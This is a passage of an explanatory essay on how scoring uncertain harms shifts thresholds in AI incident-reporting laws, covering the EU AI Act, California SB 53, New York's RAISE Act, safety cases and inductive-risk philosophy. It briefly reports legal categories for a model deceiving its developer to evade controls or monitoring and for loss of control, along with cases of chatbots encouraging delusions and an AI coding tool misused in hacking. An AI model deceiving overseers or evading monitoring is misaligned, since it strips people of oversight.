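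The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had followed NASA's rules and customs rather than knowingly taking a reckless gamble. Over several years, engineers and managers had repeatedly found O-ring damage, analysed it and judged it an acceptable risk. Each safe return made it easier to accept the damage the next time. She called this process the *normalization of deviance*.

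Vaughan's account also changes how to interpret the conference call, because Marshall's managers routinely challenged contractors to support their recommendations with hard data. Thiokol normally recommended a launch, so the managers were used to testing the case for flying, but this time it recommended a delay and they tested that instead. This could make the engineers feel that someone had reversed the burden of proof, even if nobody had decided to.

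Boisjoly's testimony and Vaughan's explanation can both be right, but they call for different remedies. Protecting engineers from commercial pressure would address the commission's criticism. If Vaughan is right, that protection would not have been enough, because well-meaning managers could still have demanded proof of danger from anyone who wanted to wait. NASA would also have needed a rule against launching while a serious doubt about a Criticality 1 part was unresolved.

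### Making the operator argue for safety

In some industries, operators bear the burden of showing in writing that their systems are safe. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended that operators of offshore installations submit a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore installations since 1992.

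For the depot, the main claim might be that the forklifts are acceptably unlikely to kill anyone. It would depend on smaller claims: that the sensors detect people, that the forklifts can stop in time, and that both remain true in dust and poor light. The operator would have to support each claim with tests or records. If nobody had tested the sensors on a crouching person, the argument would be incomplete, and a regulator could refuse permission until the operator supplied the missing evidence. The three near misses would count as evidence against the claim about sensors, even though they injured nobody.

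A safety case can fail if the people who write it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers in the design, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The project still went through, and people treated the aircraft as safe even though the exercise was meant to fill such gaps.

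Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to make a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She also found little research on whether safety cases prevent accidents better than other methods. An independent reviewer can help, but only with enough time and expertise to challenge a safety case that may run to hundreds of pages.

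Haddon-Cave proposed calling the document a "risk case" to turn attention back to the dangers. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. At the depot, that would mean paying someone to find every position in which the sensor fails to detect a person, starting with those nobody has tested.

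## What low scores do to laws that act at a set severity

Safety-case rules require an operator to persuade a regulator that a system is safe before anyone gets hurt, but most of the new laws on AI incidents apply only after a harm occurs. They require a developer to report a harm to the government once it reaches a certain severity, so how the developer records an uncertain harm helps determine whether the law applies.

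### How a scoring rule moves a threshold

Suppose a law requires a report once an AI system has caused 50 deaths, and investigators can estimate the number only to within a factor of three. A developer that records the lower bound divides the best estimate by three, so it reports only when that estimate reaches 150. A developer that records the upper bound multiplies the best estimate by three, so it reports when that estimate reaches about 17. The first developer's threshold is nine times the second's under the same law.

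If the threshold is *T* and the uncertainty factor is *u*, the best estimate has to reach *T* × *u* under lower-bound scoring and *T* ÷ *u* under upper-bound scoring. One is therefore *u*² times the other. For a threshold of 50:

| Uncertainty factor | Best estimate that triggers a report, scoring low | Best estimate that triggers a report, scoring high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 55 | about 45 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
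| 3 | 150 | about 17 |
| 10 | 500 | 5 |

The scoring rule also sets a standard of proof. If the factor of three marks the 95% range of a log-normal curve, like the one in the housing example, a best estimate of 150 deaths means a 97.5% chance that more than 50 people died. At a best estimate of 100, the chance is about 89%, but a developer that scores low still reports nothing. If legislators want that much certainty before a duty begins, they can write it into the law.

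Legislators argue over such numbers. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the state's AI safety law, gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and the final law uses 50. A company that scored harms at a third of its estimates would in effect raise the threshold to 150, more than reversing that change without a vote.

### One death in Europe, if the system caused it

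The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, under which an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to at least one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
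- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to require a report, so nobody has to estimate the death toll. The uncertainty is usually about the cause. Under the reporting rule, published by the European Commission as *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, within ten days at most. The limit is two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or infringes people's rights across several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

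A duty to report suspected links requires less proof than a court would. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its diagnostic software led a doctor to miss a fatal illness. It has to report that suspicion, even though the patient's family would lose a civil case that required them to show the link was more likely than not.

For harm short of death, the draft guidance is less clear. It treats an incident as the cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or if this is "reasonably likely respectively more probable". A 40% chance might count as reasonably likely, but it is not more probable than not. The draft also excludes incidents caused by unexpected user mistakes, which gives a provider another reason to conclude that its system was not responsible.

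The draft favours reporting in some uncertain cases but not in others. A company that cannot yet tell whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible should send an initial report. But the draft requires reports of rights breaches only when they significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", and it does not say how large. Suppose the housing-benefit fault had rejected people because of their ethnicity. The auditor's ten confirmed cases might not look large-scale, while the safety officer's 1,000 would, so the software company's choice between those figures could decide whether it reports the fault.

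The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission invited comments on a draft until that November. Its later proposal to simplify the Act listed the guidance as still under preparation. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the draft, and it is unclear whether a final version has followed.

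The simplification became law as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but delays the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

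The reporting duty is in another chapter, which the Omnibus does not appear to have delayed. On paper, providers of high-risk systems have therefore had to report serious incidents since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so few companies are likely to consider themselves bound before then.

Separate EU rules, already in force, cover the most capable general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model, with no mention of death or injury. It also lists a 15-day limit for reporting harm to mental health.

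### Three American states with one definition

California, New York and Illinois regulate *frontier developers*, which train AI models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and this results in death or bodily injury.
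- A *catastrophic risk* materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The figure of 50 comes from the definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would exceed the threshold of 50.

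A single injury can therefore trigger a report after a loss of control, and how a developer scores uncertain harm matters most when people misuse a model. Suppose a criminal has an AI agent attack hospital computers unsupervised. Doctors can link 12 deaths to the attack, and a comparison with normal death rates suggests 60, with a range from 20 to 180. Leaving injuries aside, a developer that records 60 deaths passes the threshold, but one that records 20 does not. On the log-normal curve, there is about a 63% chance that more than 50 people died.

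California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define the word. City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, took it to mean that an incident must definitely have happened. New York chose a lower standard of proof. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, gives the developer 72 hours from learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A 63% chance would probably support that belief, though the law gives no percentage.

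Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill before final passage, uses New York's standard of proof.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
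|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | One death or one case of serious harm to health | One death or injury after weight theft or loss of control; more than 50 people for a catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California |
| Proof needed | Reasonable likelihood of a causal link; suspicion if someone died | Developer has "discovered" the incident | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
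| Usual time limit | 15 days, or 10 for a death | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

A "reasonable belief" standard helps only if the people who apply it see the full range of estimates. If the developer's incident log contains only the number 20, a company lawyer reading it has no reason to believe that more than 50 people died. An engineer who adopts a scoring rule to keep records tidy can therefore keep the standard from working in the uncertain cases legislators wrote it for.

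All three states also require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If thieves copy a model and nobody has yet been hurt, the theft does not count. A July 2025 draft of the California law would have covered thefts that could lead to safety risks. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, an amendment that September limited the duty to cases involving injury or death. A later California State Assembly analysis lists the change among several that narrowed the bill.

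Under New York's law, large developers can also argue that another person or factor caused a harm, as IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, points out. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules of this kind catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up their own framework from AI laws and from older rules in fields such as public health and finance. It has eight criteria:

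1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Does it need immediate attention whether or not harm has followed, as with help in making a biological weapon or the theft of a model?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale like MIT's?
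6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems?

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point. Five qualified for international escalation, two qualified for an alert, and the other three were discarded. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as when attackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool in a hacking campaign against critical infrastructure.

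Two other cases exposed a gap in the severity scale, which has no way to add harms across categories. In one, thousands of people used Grok, a chatbot with an image generator, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 pictures an hour. In the other, people who used chatbots from several companies suffered psychological harm. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and any number of 3s remains below a threshold of 4.

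Adding the levels would not work, because they are only ranks and two categories may describe the same distress. But the gap makes scoring low a more serious problem. Suppose an incident has harmed people in three ways, each with a 40% chance of being level 4 rather than 3. If those chances are independent, there is a 78% probability that at least one is a 4 (1 − 0.6³). An assessor who chooses the lower level whenever in doubt records three 3s, and nobody escalates the incident.

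Gomez and colleagues still classified both cases for escalation, because the fourth criterion let them combine related events and judge the total. They do not fully explain how the total could reach level 4 when neither case reached it under the scale's written descriptions. The result seems to depend on their judgement that the harm was severe, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

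The framework also took the lower reading of an uncertain case. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. The framework discarded the case as needing no international response. A result of "unclear" would have recorded that AI's involvement was unconfirmed.

### Why the laws miss some harms

Gomez and colleagues used these ten cases and the legal texts to identify four patterns that cause authorities to miss incidents. The cases tested the researchers' own framework, so the evidence about the laws comes mainly from the texts.

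Some laws apply only once harm is confirmed, even when the danger is visible earlier. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model or obtained help with a weapon, but it cannot see what that person does next. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization already has a similar rule for diseases, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

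The researchers slightly misread California's law. They quote its rule on stolen weights as covering death, bodily injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the whistleblower chapter. The reporting chapter covers only death or bodily injury, so a theft that led to $900 million in losses but hurt nobody would not have to be reported. The law is therefore narrower than they say, which strengthens their criticism. They are right that, of the four incident types, only deception by a model can trigger a report without confirmed harm.

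Laws can also miss harm by assessing each event separately. A single fake image may score 2 or 3, while the researchers rate millions of them together at 4 or 5. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "single incident" and has no rule for combining several. The EU scheme for general-purpose models lets companies report similar incidents together, but that provision doesn't cover their combined severity.

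A third weakness is that companies cannot always test whether they have crossed a legal threshold. A developer's data will not show whether an event breached any of the EU's many obligations on fundamental rights. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to check, but a wide range of harm falls below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, but seriously injures fewer than 50 and costs less than $1 billion.

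The remaining pattern concerns ongoing harms that never become events, which the researchers call *standing conditions*. If chatbots worsen the mental health of a small share of users every week, for example, no distinct incident begins or ends. Such a condition would permanently trigger a rule that reacts to any harm of this kind, but would never trigger a rule that requires a distinct event.

The paper reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". That figure cannot cover all three, because OpenAI put the share with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. The 0.07% appears to be OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania alone. With 800 million weekly users, the two percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, so the total would be between 1.2 million and 1.76 million,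 depending on how much the groups overlap. Even a paper about missed harm can therefore understate the number of people at risk, though neither figure is a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed.

### Reporting a change in the rate

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, in which companies would measure a harm continuously and report abnormal changes in its rate, severity or distribution. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way, comparing them with a normal level and escalating when they pass a set limit.

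Under the proposal, companies would first agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI's category of signs of psychosis only partly overlaps with the distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues looked for in Claude conversations. They would then collect data continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set the limits: a sudden rise, a sustained increase or a fixed level for a particular harm.

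Suppose a chatbot company detects 1,000 conversations a week in which its model encourages a delusion, and must report a 20% rise. If cases occur independently, the weekly number would normally vary by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000), so 1,200 would be a clear warning. But a small company that detects ten cases a week would see 12 or more, also a 20% rise, by chance in about three weeks out of ten. Gomez and colleagues recognise this problem and expect that companies will probably have to pool their data.

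One advantage is that a constant undercount cancels out, like the shared errors in the self-harm estimates for 2024 and 2025. The method still works when nobody knows the total, provided the company keeps detecting the same share of cases. If detection improved, harm would appear to rise, and a real rise could go unnoticed if detection got worse.

A more serious problem is that under a rule that reacts only to increases, the starting level of harm becomes acceptable by default. A company that harms 1,000 people every week would never report anything. Slow growth can also go unreported. If the company resets its normal level each year, harm that grows by 10% a year never reaches the 20% limit, even though it more than doubles in eight years. NASA's managers came to accept O-ring damage in a similar way. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, and Gomez and colleagues include such ceilings among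 the possible triggers. They also cite a Bank of England rule that requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable.

### The case for a high threshold

There are good reasons for high thresholds. The Commission's draft guidance defends its narrow reading of rights breaches as a filter, since authorities could otherwise receive reports that call for no action. The FDA has had this problem with uninformative safety reports. If each report took two working days to review, an agency would need about 45 full-time staff to handle 5,000 reports a year, but only two to handle 200.

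A clear number also makes it easier for companies to know what the law requires. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely criticised the EU definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. A developer that could face a $1 million penalty can fairly expect to know when it must report, and "more than 50 people" is easier to apply than "serious harm". High thresholds also reduce costs for smaller companies, which is one of the California law's stated concerns.

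These arguments support setting a high threshold openly, but they don't justify low scores. Lower-bound scoring filters out the incidents with the weakest evidence, which may be the most serious. Suppose incident A has a best estimate of 140 deaths with an uncertainty factor of three, and incident B has a best estimate of 60 with a factor of 1.1. Their lower bounds are about 47 and 55. With a threshold of 50, the developer reports B but not A, although A probably killed more than twice as many people and has about a 97% chance of exceeding the threshold. Legislators who want fewer reports could raise the threshold to 100 and use best estimates, which would keep A and drop B.

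Lower-bound scoring does not give companies much legal certainty unless the law prescribes the method. Two developers with the same evidence could use different uncertainty factors and reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to report.

An unnecessary report also harms the developer less than a public accusation would. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and allow developers to amend the reports, so a company can report an uncertain incident and correct the details later. The agency still has to read each report, so the burden of unnecessary reports is a stronger argument against reporting minor incidents than against reporting uncertain but potentially severe ones.

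### Thresholds a company can measure

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, offers a middle course between vague words and very high numbers. Gomez and colleagues list several of its thresholds:

- more than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients, affected
- a disruption lasting more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
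- a financial impact above €100,000

Financial firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause. Three failures of the same payment system, each affecting 40,000 different clients, would together pass the 100,000-client threshold.

A scoring rule can move these thresholds less because firms can measure most of the relevant quantities well. If a bank knows the number of affected clients to within 5%, scoring low raises the effective threshold from 100,000 to 105,000, and scoring high lowers it to about 95,000. Using several measures also helps, because a bank may not know for weeks how much money its customers lost, but it can see on the first day that the system has been down for 24 hours.

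DORA also limits what some companies must report under the AI Act. Where providers already have equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gives DORA as an example of such duties. A bank would report an outage of its credit-scoring system under DORA, and discrimination by the system against applicants under the AI Act.

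Chatbot companies could easily report some of DORA's measures, such as how many users received a faulty version of a model and how long it stayed in use, but distress and dependence are much harder to measure. Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds tend to favour harms that are easy to quantify. A law that copied only DORA's countable measures might therefore require a report about a day-long outage but not about a chatbot that had no technical faults and encouraged its users' delusions.

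## Whether assessors should lean in either direction

Anyone who sets a legal threshold or a rule for doubtful scores has to decide how sure people must be before they act. Decision theorists have a simple way to work this out from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost-of-error rule

In the housing case, reopening one rejected application costs the city $100 in staff time. If the rejection was wrong and the city leaves the file closed, the family loses $2,000 in benefits.

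Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly, which is $100. Let *L* be the cost of missing a real harm. This is $1,900 rather than $2,000, because the city would have had to spend $100 to prevent the loss. If *p* is the probability that the rejection was wrong, the expected costs of a mistake are:

- for reopening the file, (1 − *p*) × *C*
- for leaving it closed, *p* × *L*

Reopening is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

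*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

Here *L* is 19 times *C*, so the city should reopen any file with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The caseworker's guess of 100 wrong rejections in 1,000 gives a 10% chance, so the city should reopen them all, spending $100,000 to recover an expected $200,000 for the families. The auditor's ten cases would give 1%, and the city would reopen nothing. (This is not the 5% significance level used in epidemiology.)

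| Cost of missing a harm, compared with acting needlessly | Act when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/39 as much | 97.5% |
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 25% |
| 19 times as much | 5% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

The table can also be read in reverse, since any standard of proof implies how much worse one mistake is than the other. A civil court that asks whether a claim is more likely true than not treats both mistakes as equally bad. A developer that reports an incident only when the low end of its 95% interval passes 50 deaths is demanding 97.5% certainty, as if an unnecessary report were 39 times as bad as failing to report a catastrophe. That would be very hard to defend.

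The rule puts all the caution into the threshold for action, so assessors should report the probability they actually believe. If an assessor divides every probability by five to avoid exaggerating, a city that acts at a reported 5% will act only when the assessor's actual estimate is 25%, as if a missed harm were only three times as bad as a needless review. Multiplying by five instead lowers the actual threshold to 1%. Nichols and Zeckhauser's objection to stacked caution, which they raised against high estimates, therefore applies equally to low ones.

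When the size of a harm is uncertain, this calculation should use the mean. The city breaks even on reopening the files if 50 of the 1,000 rejections were wrong. If it used the most likely number on the log-normal curve, about 25, it would leave the files closed. But the mean is about 200, so reopening them would on average recover four times what it costs.

### What the rule leaves out

The calculation assumes that acting prevents the harm. If half of the wrongly rejected families have moved away and the city can't find them, reopening a wrongly rejected file recovers only $1,000 on average, and the threshold doubles to 10%.

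It also assumes that somebody knows the probability. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) discusses an alternative from the statistician Abraham Wald called *minimax*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, the city wastes $100 if it reopens a file and has a net loss of $1,900 if it doesn't. Under minimax, it would reopen the file even if the chance of a mistake were one in a million.

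Jeffrey called minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism" because anyone who follows it acts as if nature were an opponent trying to hurt them. Under the opposite rule, "minimin", people act as if they lived in the best of all possible worlds. He thought both rules made the same mistake, because what happens in nature does not depend on what people like or fear. An assessor who always records the upper bound, or always the lower one, makes that mistake too. Jeffrey accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

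A rough range is often enough to avoid this problem. If the city knows only that the chance of a wrong rejection is between 8% and 40%, it should reopen the file, because the whole range is above 5%. If the range is 1% to 40%, the city can't decide by the rule and has a good reason to pay for better evidence.

Waiting for that evidence can be better than acting at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the city wrongly rejected a family, and a search of the archives will settle the matter within a month. Reopening the file now has an expected cost of $90 (a 90% chance of wasting $100). Waiting has an expected cost of only $20, because a wrongly rejected family would get its money late, which might cost it $200. But if the family would be evicted during that month and back payments could not restore its home, waiting would risk the whole $1,900, for an expected cost of $190. So waiting is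 a good policy only if the evidence is really on its way and any harm done in the meantime can be undone.

The rule also adds the city's cost of a review to the family's loss of the benefit. A city that considered only its own budget would set *L* at zero and never reopen a file, however strong the evidence.

### Must scientists weigh the cost of error?

These calculations concern decisions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't easily separate making decisions from finding out what is true, though many would say that only the second is their job. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

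Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. If releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the cost-of-error rule requires 99.9% confidence that the drug is safe. If selling bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, 80% is enough. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously chosen a figure.

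In both of Rudner's industrial examples, the hypothesis is that something is safe or sound. A "negligible" rating for an AI incident is a hypothesis of the same kind, so his argument does not support assessors who enter "negligible" because they have little evidence. If missing a serious harm is worse than raising a false alarm, assessors should require stronger evidence before entering "negligible" than before "severe".

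Jeffrey agreed that the consequences of error should affect what people do, but he denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a laboratory testing a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor who plans to inject children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who plans to inject pet monkeys. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it may give one of them the wrong answer. If it used the doctor's stricter standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey wanted the laboratory to give both customers the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

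Rudner had already considered this reply. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, which could also be mistaken. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that the objection was one of the weightiest against him. In practice, a small error in the reported probability often matters little. If an assessor reports a 30% chance of a wrong rejection when the evidence supports 25%, the city should still reopen the file. The same five-point error would matter if the reported figure were 7%.

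### A form with room for one score

Jeffrey's solution works only if assessors can record the probability. Suppose the reports of an incident leave a 60% chance that it belongs at level 2 on a five-level severity scale and a 40% chance that it belongs at level 4, but the form allows only one number. The average, 2.8, means little because the levels are only ranks.

A charity deciding whether to telephone the victims should treat the incident as a 4, because an unnecessary call does little damage, but a newspaper deciding whether to accuse a company of causing severe harm should treat it as a 2. Either score will mislead one of them, just as the laboratory's verdict could mislead the doctor or the vet. Jeffrey's argument therefore supports changing the form, rather than favouring the low or the high score. The form could include the probability or give separate scores for separate uses.

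Even a better form would not reveal every choice that affected the score. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended Rudner's argument to decisions scientists make during a study. Her main example is a 1978 experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some slides and decided by majority vote.

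A pathologist who calls every borderline slide non-cancerous will produce few false positives, but will make dioxin look safer than it is. One who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. For example, imagine two groups of 50 rats:

| | Clear tumours | Borderline slides | Rate if borderline slides don't count | Rate if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given dioxin | 10 | 8 | 20% | 36% |
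| Not given dioxin | 2 | 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Difference | | | 16 points | 30 points |

The usual remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received the chemical. This would work if borderline slides were equally common in both groups. If each group had four, the difference between the groups would be 16 points under either rule. But in the Dow study most borderline slides came from rats given the higher doses, and the pathologists could recognise those rats by the other damage to their livers. After the 1990 reading lowered the estimated risk, Maine relaxed its rules on dioxin.

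Douglas argued that values can affect how much evidence a scientist requires but cannot count as evidence themselves, so her view does not let scientists believe whatever is convenient. She thought scientists have to consider the consequences of error at these early stages because nobody else can. For example, a regulator who sees only the final tumour count doesn't know which slides were borderline.

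AI incident scores depend on similar choices, such as whether to list a child's refusal to sleep alone as psychological harm in the AI Incident Tracker's summary of a news report. Adding a probability to the final rating would not restore a harm left out of the summary. The assessors also cannot easily follow Douglas's advice, because they don't know everyone who will use the database or how badly a mistake would affect each of them.

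### Hedging instead of choosing

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists should keep moral and political values out of their findings, because otherwise a handful of experts would make choices that belong to elected governments.

Betz called the argument from inductive risk "very strong and convincing" if scientists may give only plain answers, such as "dioxin causes cancer" or "it doesn't". But he pointed out that scientists can hedge. They can give a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say only that a harm is possible. If doubts remain, they can weaken the statement further until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. In the table above, the difference between the groups must be between 14 and 32 points, whatever the borderline slides really show, so a scientist who reports that range has not leaned in either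 direction.

Betz's model was the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. When scientists understand a process poorly, they can simply say so. They should give a full probability distribution only when they have the data or expert judgement to support one. Betz therefore asks for less than Jeffrey, who wanted a probability for every hypothesis.

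In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas objected that deciding whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough is also a moral judgement. Betz replied that some hedged statements are so safe that no remaining doubt could matter to a decision. He seems right about the range of 14 to 32 points, which follows from arithmetic once the clear cases are agreed. But a statement can be safe because it contains very little information. "Between 10 and 1,000 of the rejections were wrong" is almost beyond doubt, but the city could not use it to decide whether to reopen the files.

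Assessors can't hedge on a scale that allows only one score per incident, and Betz accepts that the argument against him is strong in this situation. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion partly by generalising Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate. Someone who has to fit an uncertain belief into one of five categories must decide which way to round it, and evidence about the incident alone can't settle that. Allowing "at least level 2" as a score would remove much of the problem, and allowing "level 2 to 4" would remove more.

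### The case for high, fixed standards

If each rater decides personally how bad an error would be, two raters with different values may score the same incident differently. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt thinks scientists should avoid this by following shared conventions. As Boulicault and Schroeder (2021) explain in *Public Trust in Science*, he reasons that researchers depend on one another's results, and that it would be extremely laborious to find out how each colleague had balanced false positives against false negatives. For example, one article about a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider had 2,926 authors. Shared conventions also prevent a scientist paid by a tobacco company from demanding more proof of harm than everyone else does.

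Wilholt's argument is a good reason to have a fixed rule for doubtful scores, but not a reason to choose the lower score, since a rule of always choosing the higher one would make raters equally consistent. Wilholt sometimes suggests that the choice of convention matters less than whether all scientists follow it, although Boulicault and Schroeder think he would accept only conventions within a reasonable range.

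In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, the philosopher Stephen John (2015) offers a reason to set a high standard of proof for public scientific claims. Scientists who address the public don't know who will read their claims or how much proof each reader wants. Suppose a scientist who is 90% sure that an insecticide is killing wild bees announces that it is. A reader who fears poor harvests more than the loss of bees might want to be almost certain before accepting this. That reader can't rely on the announcement, even if she trusts the scientist's expertise. If scientists announce only what is nearly certain, almost everyone can accept it without investigating how they reached it. John uses research on neonicotinoid insecticides to argue that the case for bringing values into science does not apply to public communication.

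The best argument for scoring AI incidents conservatively is that journalists, insurers, regulators and AI companies all use public databases, and a "severe" rating is more useful if all of them can accept it. This also supports the instruction that Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave their language model to choose the lower of two scores, because a high score there was a public claim that something had happened.

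But a low severity score is also a public claim. Suppose a scale has two levels, "severe" and "not severe", and raters may enter "severe" only if they are 95% sure. A rater who thinks an incident has a 90% chance of being severe must then label it "not severe", despite being only 10% sure that this label is true. An incident with a 1% chance of being severe gets the same label. Requiring strong evidence for "severe" therefore lets raters enter "not severe" on very weak evidence, so a reader who wants strong evidence that an incident was minor can't rely on the scale.

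Applying John's standard to both "severe" and "not severe" requires a third label, such as "not established". Readers could then trust the first two labels and would know that the remaining cases were unsettled. "At least level 2" also works, because it claims only what the evidence supports. John's argument therefore supports a lower bound that is labelled as one, but not an unlabelled low score.

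In *The Politics of Certainty*, John argues that policymakers should sometimes act on claims that scientists have not established, and that under any plausible conditions they would need guidance on when to do so. Like Bradford Hill, he treats the standard for a finding and the standard for action as separate questions. He adds that fairness may give policymakers reasons to be very reluctant to act on such claims. For example, a company could reasonably complain if a government closed its business over a suspicion that the company had no fair chance to answer.

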